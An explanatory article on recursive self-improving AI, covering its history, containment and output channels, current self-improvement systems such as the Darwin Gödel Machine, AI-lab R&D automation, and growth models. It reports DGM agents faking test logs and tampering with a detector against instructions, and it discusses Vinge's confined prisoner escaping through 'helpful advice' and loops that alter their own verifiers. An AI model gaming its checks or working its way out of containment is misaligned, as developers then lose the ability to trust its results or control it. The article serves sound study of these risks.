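# Self-Improving AI: Whether It Has Limits, and Whether It Can Be Contained While Its Inventions Are Used

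## The argument and where it came from

Self-improving AI is artificial intelligence that changes its own code, weights, tools or training so that it performs better. (The weights of a neural network are the numbers it learns in training.) A chess program that tunes its own play improves itself in this sense, but only at chess. Self-improvement becomes *recursive* when each gain also makes the system better at producing the next one, as might happen with a program that designs AI programs. Since the 1960s, writers have argued that recursive self-improvement could cause an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI speeds up its own development so much that years of progress happen in months or less.

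Many of these writers expected wonderful inventions from such a system but worried about controlling it. This is why people became interested in *containment*, meaning technical and physical limits on what a system can reach and affect outside the place where it runs. All of this was speculation for half a century, but self-improving AI is now part of companies' business plans. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) names several start-ups in the field and adds that the large AI companies are also giving the idea serious thought.

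### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

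The first step of Good's argument is true by definition, because a machine better than people at all intellectual work is better than people at designing machines. The explosion also requires each new designer to find improvements large enough to keep the chain going, and that does not follow from the definition.

Good then added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". If the machine does all the later inventing, people benefit only if they can use its inventions without losing control of it, and Good's plan for keeping control was to ask the machine. That plan fails if the machine is not docile, and people then have to rely on limits that work without its cooperation. He also did not think people could simply decline to build it, since he wrote in his opening sentence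 that human survival depends on "the early construction" of such a machine.

Later retellings often drop the condition. Conitzer's quotation of Good stops just before it. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, opens with a summary that omits it, going straight from machines that make themselves smarter to human intelligence being left far behind.

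In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good thought the main problem was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with that of a human baby would then cost many times as much, and one with that of the baby Newton only a little more. People would educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Science would then advance far faster than ever before, with medicine making giant strides every month. He guessed that this would happen in 1978. The missed date is evidence against his estimate of how hard the lizard-level machine would be to build, but it doesn't test whether an intelligent machine could design a better one.

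Good did notice one problem with motives, which was that a selfish machine might not want to design a better one to replace it. He suggested letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. It is odd now to see self-improvement proposed as a solution to a control problem. He also wanted there to be only one such "oracle" in the end, controlled by the United Nations. In later usage, an oracle is a system that may answer questions but not act.

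### The premises and their critics

Put together with the worries that later writers added, the argument runs:

1. A system can improve its own ability to improve.
2. No ceiling on ability lies near the human level.
3. The system's goals may not survive the changes it makes to itself.
4. Its inventions are worth having.
5. People should therefore run it, but under containment.

The conclusion depends on two things the list leaves out, an *output channel* and a *verifier*. The output channel is the permitted route by which answers, designs or proofs leave the container while the system stays inside. The verifier checks whether an invention works, and may be a test suite, a proof checker, an experiment or a person.

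Critics who deny that a system can improve its own ability to improve have usually cited past failures. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, describes the "bootstrap fallacy", a dictum with a fairly strong following among AI researchers. Decades of programs meant to improve themselves had stalled at a disappointingly low level, and the dictum's adherents concluded that unbounded self-improvement was a mistaken idea. They most often cited Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko, the second of which could modify its own rules of thumb. Hall sets out two further arguments on the critics' behalf. The first is that animals learn only up to a clear limit, and humans show no runaway self-improvement. The second is that a system needs strong built-in assumptions to learn quickly, and these narrow what it can learn.

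Hall took the opposite view. He pointed out that an individual scientist has a poor memory, ages and dies, but the scientific community carries on, with no visible upper bound on what it can learn. He argued that anyone who could build a machine equal to a person could also build one that emulates the community. This answers the argument from animals fairly well. But scientists have laboratories, instruments and a world to test their ideas against, so the example gives little reason to think a machine could do as much in isolation.

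There is also newer evidence since 2007. Conitzer, as an ordinary user, asked an AI system to train as large a language model as it could. It trained a small one from scratch after a single prompt, and when he asked for improvements, it tried and evaluated a range of them, apparently with some success. The new model was far weaker than the system that trained it, so this was not recursive self-improvement, and Conitzer still thinks a serious attempt might fizzle out. But his trial undercuts the older objection that programs cannot do this work at all.

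Good himself raised a separate objection in 1962, that intelligence might have a ceiling near the human level. He wrote that a brain with too many neurons might face problems of organisation it could not overcome, just as firms and countries can grow too large. He preferred other explanations for why people are not cleverer, and called it "odds on" that machines face no such ceiling. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a researcher at the Singularity Institute, gave a better reason to doubt the ceiling in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002). He argued that humans are merely the first species intelligent enough for rapid cultural growth and science, so it would be an astonishing coincidence if the limits on all minds, whether built from neurons or transistors, were exactly at the human level.

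That counts against a ceiling at the human level, but it doesn't show how far above us a ceiling might be. Yudkowsky conceded that a bound was conceivable, though he saw no evidence for one. The argument may not need to rule one out, because a ceiling far above us would still allow everything people hope for and fear. In a reply to the computer scientist Drew McDermott, Muehlhauser (2012) pointed out that an intelligence explosion requires only that a program improve itself until it vastly outperforms humans.

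The premise about goals is the least visible one in Good. His proviso requires a docile machine but leaves open whether the machines it designs would also be docile. *Safety drift* is the gradual loss of a system's safeguards or intended goals as it changes. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) took this danger seriously but thought it was avoidable. He wanted builders to aim for a goal system whose "Friendliness", his word for reliably benefiting people and not harming them, would persist through drastic changes in the system's intelligence and design. Someone who believes this is achievable will put much more effort into goals than into containment.

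The disagreement is over how soon the inventions would matter, since hardly anyone says they would be worthless. An associate editor of the volume containing Good's 1962 essay added a note warning that some scientific problems might hold up even a very good artificial intelligence for a very long time. The futurist Max More, in a passage quoted in The Daily Omnivore's *Recursive Self-improvement* (2015), expected the old rules to hold for years because of the need to collaborate, organise and turn ideas into physical changes. Anthropic, which sells AI systems, made a similar argument in a 2026 post that Conitzer cites, saying that greater intelligence does not make it possible to learn what a drug does over decades of use before those decades have passed. These critics do not dispute premise 4, but their arguments make it much less urgent.

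People reject the conclusion for two reasons. Some people Conitzer met at a safety workshop in October 2026 doubted that anyone should start the process under present conditions. Others accept that someone will start it but doubt that containment would hold. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge took the second view in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), where he called confinement "intrinsically impractical".

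### Three meanings of "unlimited"

Much of the disagreement over limits arises because "unlimited" improvement has several meanings. It can mean that a system has no ceiling on its *ability*, so that no concept or problem stays permanently beyond it. It can mean that there is no ceiling on *speed*. It can also mean *independence*, where the system keeps improving without needing people or the outside world.

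Vinge separates speed from ability with the example of a dog's mind run at enormous speed. He asks, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" Presumably it would not, because a dog's mind has the same limits however fast it runs.

Hall drew the same line more formally. He used "universality" for a hypothetical level of learning capability at which a program can improve itself without limit, and he treated the question of whether such a level exists as separate from processor speed. A machine that can build its own equal need not have reached universality, which would require it to build an endless series of better machines. Hall calculated that ten years of hardware progress at the pace of Moore's law, the historical trend of steadily cheaper computing, would let a human-level program run a thousand times as fast as a person. It could read an average book in one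 second and complete a college course, including homework, in ten minutes. He left open whether a fast mind of ordinary ability would ever improve itself or would simply get a lot of work done.

Independence is the sense that matters most for containment, and the hardest to define. Yudkowsky's 2002 paper calls a process "open-ended" once it can continue without human programmers, because by the time the system has used up the improvements it can see, they have made it clever enough to see more. Such a process would still need electricity, chips and experiments. When Conitzer's workshop group tried to define recursive self-improvement, it had trouble deciding how much human involvement the term allows. If the term still applies when people carry out some of the steps, Conitzer thinks it already seems to be happening. If people only supply hardware and approve proposals, he worries that they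 might go on approving steps they no longer understand because the AI argues that the steps are safe.

A system that depends on outside resources is easier to contain, because people can withhold the chips, laboratory time or approval it needs. But a system cut off from experiments may invent less.

### Confinement, seed AI and a digital reserve

Vinge wrote his essay for a NASA symposium. He quoted Good's passage, including its proviso, and wrote that Good had captured the essence of the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Such a machine, Vinge argued, would not be humankind's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. He then discussed the engineer Eric Drexler's proposal to confine superhuman machines physically or by rules, so that people could examine and safely use the machines' results. Vinge called this Good's machine "with a dose of caution".

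Vinge offered a thought experiment against physical confinement. A person is locked in a house with a narrow data link to masters who think a million times more slowly, so a year for the prisoner is about half a minute for them. Vinge argued that the prisoner, over some years of their own time, could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. The argument is stronger because the prisoner is faster than the masters but has only human ability. It assumes that the prisoner wants to get out and that the masters act on advice they have not understood. The weak point is therefore the output channel, and masters who used only what they could check would be harder to fool. Later writers tried to prove mathematically that perfect containment is impossible.

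Vinge was also sceptical of building rules into the machine's mind. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would leave the machine clearly less able than versions without them, and that human competition would favour the more dangerous models. His argument is about rivals and incentives, so it could be true even if the rules worked perfectly.

Yudkowsky called the self-improving machine a "seed AI", a name it carried through the 2000s. Foresight Institute's *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a Published* quotes his short definition of it as an AI "that can understand and rewrite its own source code". Unlike Good's machine, which starts above the human level and designs a successor, a seed AI can start far below that level and works on itself. Yudkowsky thought human programmers would do nearly all the improving in the early stages. He compared the weakest kind of self-improver to an optimising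 compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster by applying a fixed set of routines and can do nothing more once it has applied them.

Yudkowsky was more careful about pace than some of his followers. The Alignment Forum's *Recursive Self-Improvement* page states that once a system can improve its ability to improve, each step yields exponentially more than the one before. In his 2002 paper, Yudkowsky explicitly did not promise that early growth would be exponential, and he did not cap later growth at an exponential rate. He thought the pace depended on whether one improvement would trigger another, and that one a third, or whether each would lead to no more.

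In his 2001 book-length paper, Yudkowsky argued that designers of a seed AI should not rely on containment. He noted that an engineer designing a toll bridge plans for far more traffic than anyone expects, while the accountant plans for less. He wanted AI designers to think like the engineer and assume that a system may change its own architecture quickly, with no human input or real-world experience along the way, and that nobody can forcibly constrain it. This is sensible as a safety margin. Yudkowsky also thought an extremely fast takeoff was the most likely outcome, but that is a forecast and needs its own evidence.

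The picture of a program rewriting its source code is somewhat dated. The leading companies now build neural networks, which, according to the Alignment Forum page itself, would probably have a harder time improving themselves than systems designed for the purpose. Conitzer defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system creating a better AI system, which then does the same. This definition is closer to Good's chain of designers than to Yudkowsky's seed AI.

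*A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms* (Ray, 1995) proposed the whole scheme, including containment and the use of its products, but with evolution in place of a designer. Thomas Ray, a tropical biologist by background, wanted to run a program called Tierra on thousands of networked computers, using their idle time. Tierra simulates a computer that nobody has built, on which short programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for processor time. Ray hoped for a digital counterpart of the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms in the fossil record, and for software that no human would have thought of. This is not self-improvement under the definition above, since selection makes the changes and no organism redesigns itself, but it was meant to run without anyone directing it.

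Tierra also had a very low ceiling. Ray reported that on a single computer, a simple program of twenty to sixty bytes that copied itself quickly was unbeatable, because anything more complex took longer to reproduce. Tierra could run without human direction but lacked the ability to progress, the reverse of Vinge's dog. Ray hoped that a large and varied network would reward more complicated behaviour.

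Ray argued that the project was safe because the organisms' code could run only on the imaginary computer and was inert data to a real one. Software that does not evolve would carry every message between computers, with hard limits on volume. Sun Microsystems hired an independent security expert to review the project. Ray compared the arrangement to email, whose human senders nobody can control and are sometimes malicious, but whose messages don't harm the network because they are just data. The comparison is fair for sixty-byte organisms, but Vinge's prisoner also sends only data, and the damage comes when somebody acts on it.

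Ray gave an unusually concrete plan for extracting useful products. Digital naturalists would watch the reserve, capture promising organisms, breed them in laboratories and "neuter" them so that they could not multiply once customers had them. Nobody would be able to check the evolved code, but he did not think anybody needed to. The owner of a guard-dog puppy, he argued, cannot inspect its neural circuitry but can tell whether it barks at strangers and is friendly to the family. He accepted that this ruled out uses that demand precision, such as accounting software. He also suggested translating the finished product's code to run directly on ordinary machines, which would make it faster. The product would then run outside the virtual computer that had contained it, and the buyer could judge it only by its behavior.

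## How a system improves itself

Ray's organisms changed through random mutation. In most current systems, a large language model proposes the changes, but the rest of the cycle is similar. The system builds a variant of itself with the proposed change and tests the variant with a verifier. It keeps the variant if the result is good enough, discards it if not, and starts again.

*When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, describes a small version of this loop that the company runs with each of its Claude models. Researchers give Claude code that trains a small AI model and ask for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher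 needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that these multiples depend on how inefficient the starting code is and should not be taken as speed-ups of real training runs.

Making the code faster does not improve Claude's ability to speed up code. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) distinguishes a system from its *improver*, the procedure that proposes changes to it. In Anthropic's test, the improver is Claude, which is the same in the last round as in the first, so the loop is not recursive.

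### What a system can change

The easiest parts of an AI system to change are outside the model. Engineers turn a language model into an agent by adding a *harness*, which consists of instructions, memory, tools and the code that connects them. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, point out that the agent can edit this harness. An agent that saves a note about what worked last time has changed its memory, and one that writes itself a better search tool has changed its code. Such changes can accumulate indefinitely without altering the model's weights. By contrast, a model that redrafts an answer improves only that answer, not the system that produced it.

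Changing the weights requires training. An early method called STaR has a model write out its reasoning on many problems, keeps the reasoning that led to correct answers, and trains the model on it. A more ambitious system can also change the training process by choosing different data or trying different techniques.

None of this is recursive by itself. A model can get much better at mathematics by training on its own correct answers while the method of filtering and training stays as its designers left it. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2015 classification by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy that separates three kinds of change. *Self-modification* changes a program's code without necessarily improving it, as some computer viruses do. *Weak* recursive self-improvement raises performance within a fixed method, with diminishing returns. *Strong* recursive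 self-improvement increases a system's ability to improve itself. The 2026 paper concludes that no deployed system has convincingly reached the strong kind.

Researchers have built small programs designed to improve themselves. STOP, which Zelikman and colleagues published in 2024, is about the simplest. According to the summary in *Dalek* (2026), STOP's improver is a program that takes in another program and tries to raise its score. The researchers then ran the improver on itself. Average performance rose over the rounds with GPT-4 as the underlying model but fell with weaker models. A program that can edit its improver may therefore make it worse, and the outcome seems to depend on how capable the model was to begin with.

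A loop can also change its own verifier, in which case a rising score may only mean that the test got easier. Of 90 systems whose creators describe them as recursively self-improving, Chen, Zhu and Zheng found 14 that change their own evaluator, rubric or tests. Eight of the 14 papers report no fixed outside standard for judging those changes. Changing the evaluator is still unusual. Nearly all the work in Chen, Wang and Qu's survey improves a system against a fixed external test, with people auditing the results.

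### From proof to testing

The strictest design for a recursive loop is the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. It is a program that holds a formal description of itself, its hardware and what is known about its surroundings, along with a utility function, which is a number for the program to maximise. One part of the program searches for proofs. The machine may rewrite any of its code, including the proof searcher, but only after proving this:

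*expected utility if it rewrites now > expected utility if it leaves the code alone and keeps searching*

The right-hand side includes every better rewrite the machine might find later, so a proof also shows that waiting for one isn't worthwhile. One theorem covers changes to every part of the program, including the proof searcher, so the machine doesn't need a second process to improve the searcher, a third to improve the second, and so on.

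Nobody has built a full version. One reason, according to Zhang, Hu and colleagues in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), is that most changes to an AI system are impossible in practice to prove beneficial. In their example, a coding agent gets a seemingly helpful new tool for running tests. Whether the tool helps depends on how the underlying model was trained, and a tool that suits one setup may confuse an agent in another. No known set of axioms lets anyone derive how a language model with billions of weights will react. There is also a limit in principle, which Schmidhuber acknowledged. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, some useful rewrites may have no proof that they are useful, and the machine has to pass them up.

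The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), which Zhang and colleagues built in 2025, keeps the self-rewriting and replaces proof with testing. It starts from a single coding agent, made of a language model and two simple tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Each round goes like this:

1. The DGM picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
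2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at coding tasks and proposes a feature to add.
3. The parent writes that feature into its own code, which produces a child.
4. The DGM tests the child on ten coding tasks, then on more if it does well.
5. The child joins the archive if it still runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The last step matters because a change that lowers performance at first may make a better one possible later. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored below their own parents. Zhang and colleagues also tried a version without the archive, which always built on the latest working agent. This version did worse because one bad change made every later improvement harder.

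The DGM ran for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. On SWE-bench, which asks an agent to fix problems in existing Python projects, the score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements were ones a good engineer might make. The agents gained finer control over file editing, made several attempts at each task, and used another model to choose the best attempt.

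The Polyglot result also shows how a search can overstate the performance of the agents it selects. On the 50 tasks that guided the search, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. On the full benchmark, the first agent scored almost the same as before but the best one dropped to 30.7%, so nearly a third of the apparent gain disappeared. The rest of the gain looks real. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost matching the one that evolved there. Transfer in the other direction was weaker, raising the SWE-bench score only from 20.0% to 24.5%. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved SWE-bench agent scored 59.5%, against 19.0% for the original agent with the same model.

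Much of the loop stayed fixed. The model's weights never changed, so the DGM could only learn to make better use of the model it had. It also couldn't edit the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. The DGM was partly recursive because it improved itself by editing code, the same skill its tasks required. An agent that gets better at editing code should get better at editing its own code, although Zhang and colleagues describe this as an assumption.

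The DGM also gamed its own evaluation. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company that helped develop it, described the cases when it announced the system in May 2025. Some agents claimed to have run tests that never ran, and produced fake logs in which their code passed. The researchers then had the DGM work on this problem, scoring its agents with a detector for such fabrications. The DGM often solved the problem, but in some cases it tampered with what the detector relied on, against explicit instructions, and the detector reported successes that hadn't happened. The researchers could trace this because the archive records every change. In the main text of their paper, Zhang and colleagues wrote that they had found no harmful or malicious behaviour. That may be fair for a program in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running code, but an agent that defeats its detector prevents its developers from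 learning whether it works, and a loop that relies on tests will keep any agent that passes them.

As of late 2026, the DGM is mainly of historical interest. Its score of 50% on SWE-bench matched the best open-source agents of its day, but Anthropic reports that models have since come close to the maximum score.

Several successors change parts of the loop that the DGM kept fixed. Hyperagents (2026) combines the agent that does the tasks and the agent that edits it in a single program, so the method of making changes can also be changed. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes, guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. The Red Queen Gödel Machine lets its graders evolve but checks each new grader against fixed labels. In AIDE², which *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) summarises, an outer agent rewrites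 the harness of an inner research agent and keeps the changes that hold up on benchmarks it has not used before.

It isn't clear yet that this extra freedom helps. *Dalek* cites a comparison by Wang and colleagues between automatic harness evolution and a much simpler approach, letting the model use more computation on each answer. With the same feedback and computing budget for both, evolution didn't consistently do better, and its gains carried over to new tasks only to a limited extent. AIDE²'s developers tested whether their improver had improved and called the result inconclusive.

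### Retraining the model

Zhang and colleagues wanted agents to eventually retrain their own models, but left this for later because training is expensive. A-Evolve-Training, a 2026 system, moved in that direction. According to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, its task was to improve a language model with 30 billion parameters (weights). It tested different training techniques and used the results to adjust its approach to the next experiments. After four rounds, the model's benchmark performance had improved modestly.

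This goes further than editing a harness because it changes the model itself. But the model that improved was the one being trained, and the loop would be recursive only if that model took over the experiments and ran them better. Four rounds are also too few to tell whether the gains would continue.

Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, told Live Science that it was "nonsense" to expect AI to start producing better and better AIs by itself. He pointed out that systems have refined their performance through feedback for decades. He thinks true recursion would require a system to improve its training and hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world. A-Evolve-Training meets a small part of the training condition. The hardware condition requires independence from people, but a self-improving system could speed up AI research a great deal while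 people still supplied the chips.

In September 2026, researchers in China posted "The last AI built by humans", a paper that has not yet been peer reviewed. It ranks AI systems from Level 1 to Level 5. At the lower levels, people lead most of the development. At higher levels, systems increasingly identify their own weaknesses and decide how to address them, and eventually they improve their own method of improvement. The researchers concede that the effort would be pointless if developing and testing each new model cost more than the model was worth. Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at Oxford, noted that the scale describes a gradual handover, so there may never be an obvious "last" model built by humans.

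*Compile Once, Run Cheap*, a paper on software agents for robots, appears to use the same scale, which it credits to Duan and colleagues. It places its own system at the first three levels and does not claim the fifth. This restraint is useful because the term "recursive self-improvement" is broad enough to include almost any program that edits a text file and tries again.

A single ladder, however, combines two questions: how independently a system works, and whether it changes its own method of improvement. STOP edits its own improver, although people chose its goal and started every run. Another system could work alone for months without changing its method. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) sets autonomy aside and uses three criteria: whether the system acts better, whether a new training procedure is more effective, and whether the improved improver is better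 at improving itself. A system can meet the first criterion, or the first two, without any recursion.

### The loop inside the AI companies

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines recursive self-improvement as AI helping with its own research and development. This definition is broad enough that people can still carry out some of the steps. AI companies already run a loop of this kind.

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic calls this figure conservative because it counts only the lines it can trace to Claude, its tracing has gaps, and some of the remaining lines were also machine-generated. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.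 When it polled 130 research employees in March, their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Claude as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the real figure was somewhat lower.

Lines of code are a poor measure of who does the research, because a long stretch of routine code counts for more than a short change that makes a new model possible. People also still do much of the checking. Der Spiegel (2026) reported that Anthropic's developers have to go through the AI's code line by line because the AI too often invents something that doesn't work. Anthropic gives a somewhat different account, in which an automated Claude reviewer reads every proposed change, but it also says that human review has become a bottleneck.

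Choosing what to work on remains mostly a human job. In one Anthropic project, Claude-powered agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours and designed every experiment themselves. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

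Anthropic also tested Claude's judgement about what to do next. It found 129 moments when a researcher had chosen badly, and asked various models what they would have done. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the human's choice. The best model beat the human 51% of the time in November 2025, and by April 2026 the best model did so 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, when the human's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time, which suggests that Claude's judgement is still well short of a researcher's at their best.

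In September 2026 Anthropic introduced a more direct measure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale, which comes from the research organisation Epoch AI. It runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human in the loop. At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic put 26% of its AI research and development at this level in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at a level where the AI either leads or collaborates with people. No area Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

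The 26% is more informative than the 80% because it is meant to measure work rather than lines of code, but it depends on more judgement. Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to make the ratings. "Leads" also somewhat overstates the AI's role, since a person prompts and supervises the work.

OpenAI has published a cruder measure, a chart of how much AI its median researcher used each day, in dollars. According to the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2026), the figure rose from almost nothing in February to roughly $600 in late August, with most of the increase after July. The chart doesn't measure how much research this use produced.

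The closest thing to an outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to internal data and staff, and found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised another of METR's conclusions, that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up, so readers have few ways to check METR's conclusions.

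### A better product or a better improver?

Even complete data on better models would not show whether the process that makes them has improved. To find out how often researchers test this, Chen, Zhu and Zheng searched for papers posted up to 17 October 2026 that mention recursive self-improvement in the title or abstract. They found 114 that ran and evaluated an improvement loop, and 90 of these describe their own system as recursively self-improving.

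Of those 90 papers, 81 tested the final product on something beyond the tasks that guided its development. Only 54 used tasks that had played no part in any selection, and only 20 ran the whole loop at least twice and independently tested the results. The other 70 could in principle be reporting one lucky run.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng show how misleading a single run can be by analysing a loop in which every candidate is exactly as good as the original and scores differ only by chance. The loop keeps any candidate that beats the best score so far. The second score has a 1 in 2 chance of being a new record, the third has a 1 in 3 chance, and so on, so with 99 candidates the loop accepts an average of 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about 4.2 "improvements". The reported gain averages about 2.5 standard deviations of the noise, while the true gain is zero. With 80 candidates and 60 tasks each, chance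 would account for about a dozen points on SWE-bench. The DGM's 30-point rise is too large for chance alone to explain, but many papers report much smaller gains.

The claim that a loop is recursive is harder to test, because the system and its improver usually change together. Chen, Zhu and Zheng give an example with two systems, A and B, that both score zero. Any improver will raise A's score by 0.1 and B's by 0.8. If an early improver works on A and a later one on B, the later one looks eight times as good, even though the two are equally able. A better improver may also look worse if it works on a system near the top of its benchmark, which has little left to gain.

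One recommended comparison is a *swap test*, which gives the earlier and later improvers identical copies of the starting system and the same budget. Of the 26 papers that claimed a better improver, 23 reported some related comparison, but only 4 ran a swap test. In one of them, MetaRSI, the original improver raised the starting system's score by 4.9 points and the updated one raised it by 7.2. Two others also found the later improver better, and the fourth, STOP, had mixed results.

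The DGM's developers didn't run this test. They compared the full system with a version in which the first agent did all the editing, and that version's gains soon tapered off. This is good evidence that letting the editor change helps over a whole run, but it doesn't show that a late agent would beat an early one at editing the same code. Hyperagents came closer by moving its improver to new tasks, but it moved the task agent too, so either could have caused the gain.

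Chen, Zhu and Zheng's count has weaknesses as well. An AI assistant did the first pass, and when a person independently recoded 30 papers, a third reader sided with the person in 174 of 177 disagreements. The field looks worse in the corrected sample. Of its 22 papers that call their own system recursively self-improving, 45% tested on tasks that had played no part in selection and 14% tested repeated runs, compared with 60% and 22% in the full count. The swap-test figure is more reliable, because a person coded all of those comparisons. Some of the untested systems may well be better than their predecessors, however.

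MetaRSI's result covers one successful swap of an old improver for a new one, but Good's argument for an intelligence explosion depends on a long chain of such steps. To show that the gains compound, researchers would have to repeat the swap test over many generations, find that the advantage grows, and report the total resources used.

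## When improvement speeds itself up

A long chain of AI systems, each better at improving AI than the last, could speed up or stall, depending on how much each gain adds to research and how much harder the next gain is to find. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that chip-making, farming and drug development have needed many more researchers just to keep progress at the same rate. AI research could turn out differently because a better AI system might design its successor, whereas a new drug doesn't help chemists find the next one.

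### The growth condition

Most models of this loop build on a formula that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In the simplest version, AI does all the research and the amount of hardware stays fixed. S is the level of AI software, measured by how much work it gets out of each computer. When S doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so research labour grows in proportion to S.

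Multiplying research labour by S speeds up research by a factor of S^a. If a is 1, twice as many researchers find improvements twice as fast. If they duplicate one another's work or have to wait for one another's results, a is lower.

Ideas may also get harder to find as software improves, which the formula represents with a factor of S^(1−b). If b is 0, a fixed team can keep improving software by the same percentage every year. If b is 1, the team adds the same amount every year, so the percentage improvement shrinks as the total grows.

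Multiplying these factors, along with a constant k for the overall pace, gives the speed at which software improves:

*dS/dt = k · S^a · S^(1−b)*

Dividing both sides by S turns this into a growth rate:

*growth rate = k · S^(a−b)*

The growth rate rises as software improves if a is larger than b, and falls if a is smaller. Researchers usually state this as a ratio, r = a/b, which they call the *returns to research effort*, so progress speeds up when r is above 1.

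The table below works through three cases in which b is 1 and software takes 12 months to double for the first time.

| r | First five doublings (months) | Time to become about 1,000 times as good |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 | 40 months |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 12, 14.8, 18.2, 22.4, 27.6 | 30 years |

At r = 1.5, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the one before. These times have a finite sum, so the formula predicts infinitely many doublings in about 41 months. Software would become a thousand times as good in 40 months and infinitely good less than six weeks later. This is impossible, so the formula must fail at some point. At r = 0.7, each doubling takes about 1.23 times as long as the one before. The tenth takes six and a half years, but growth never stops, and software eventually passes any given level.

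Explosive growth is therefore different from unlimited growth, because r describes how the pace changes, not where the ceiling is. Growth at r = 0.7 is unlimited but not explosive. People would have much less time to adjust to a loop that runs at r = 1.5, which is explosive even if it stops after a thousandfold gain. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI runs into computational and physical limits, but they consider it uncertain how much progress is possible first.

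In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) isn't sure that anyone in the field believes growth would actually reach infinity. He suggests reading a runaway curve as the steep early part of an S-shaped one that later flattens. He also shows that growth can outpace every exponential without reaching infinity in finite time, for example if software at level S improves at a rate of S · log S. The standard formula uses only powers of S, so it leaves out this kind of growth and makes infinity look harder to avoid than it is.

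Ord gives the most weight to the *generation time*, the time it takes to go around the loop once. If that time is fixed, capabilities can't reach infinity by any finite date, however large the gain in each round. In the r = 1.5 case, the sixth doubling would take only about two months, while Chan and colleagues note that training a leading model can take three months or more. To keep up with the formula, a company would have to train much faster or keep improving a model it had already trained. But software would by then be 32 times as good as at the start, so the acceleration could become dramatic well before this limit took effect.

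This model also differs from Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, since S measures efficiency. Ord calls a runaway in S a "labour explosion", because it produces more AI researchers but not cleverer ones. He treats the model as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

### Estimates of r

Chan and colleagues take their estimates of r from a 2025 paper by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Ho and Whitfill used historical data from three subfields of AI research. They measured progress by how much less computing a system needed for training, and research labour by the number of people who had published papers in the subfield. Their central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9.

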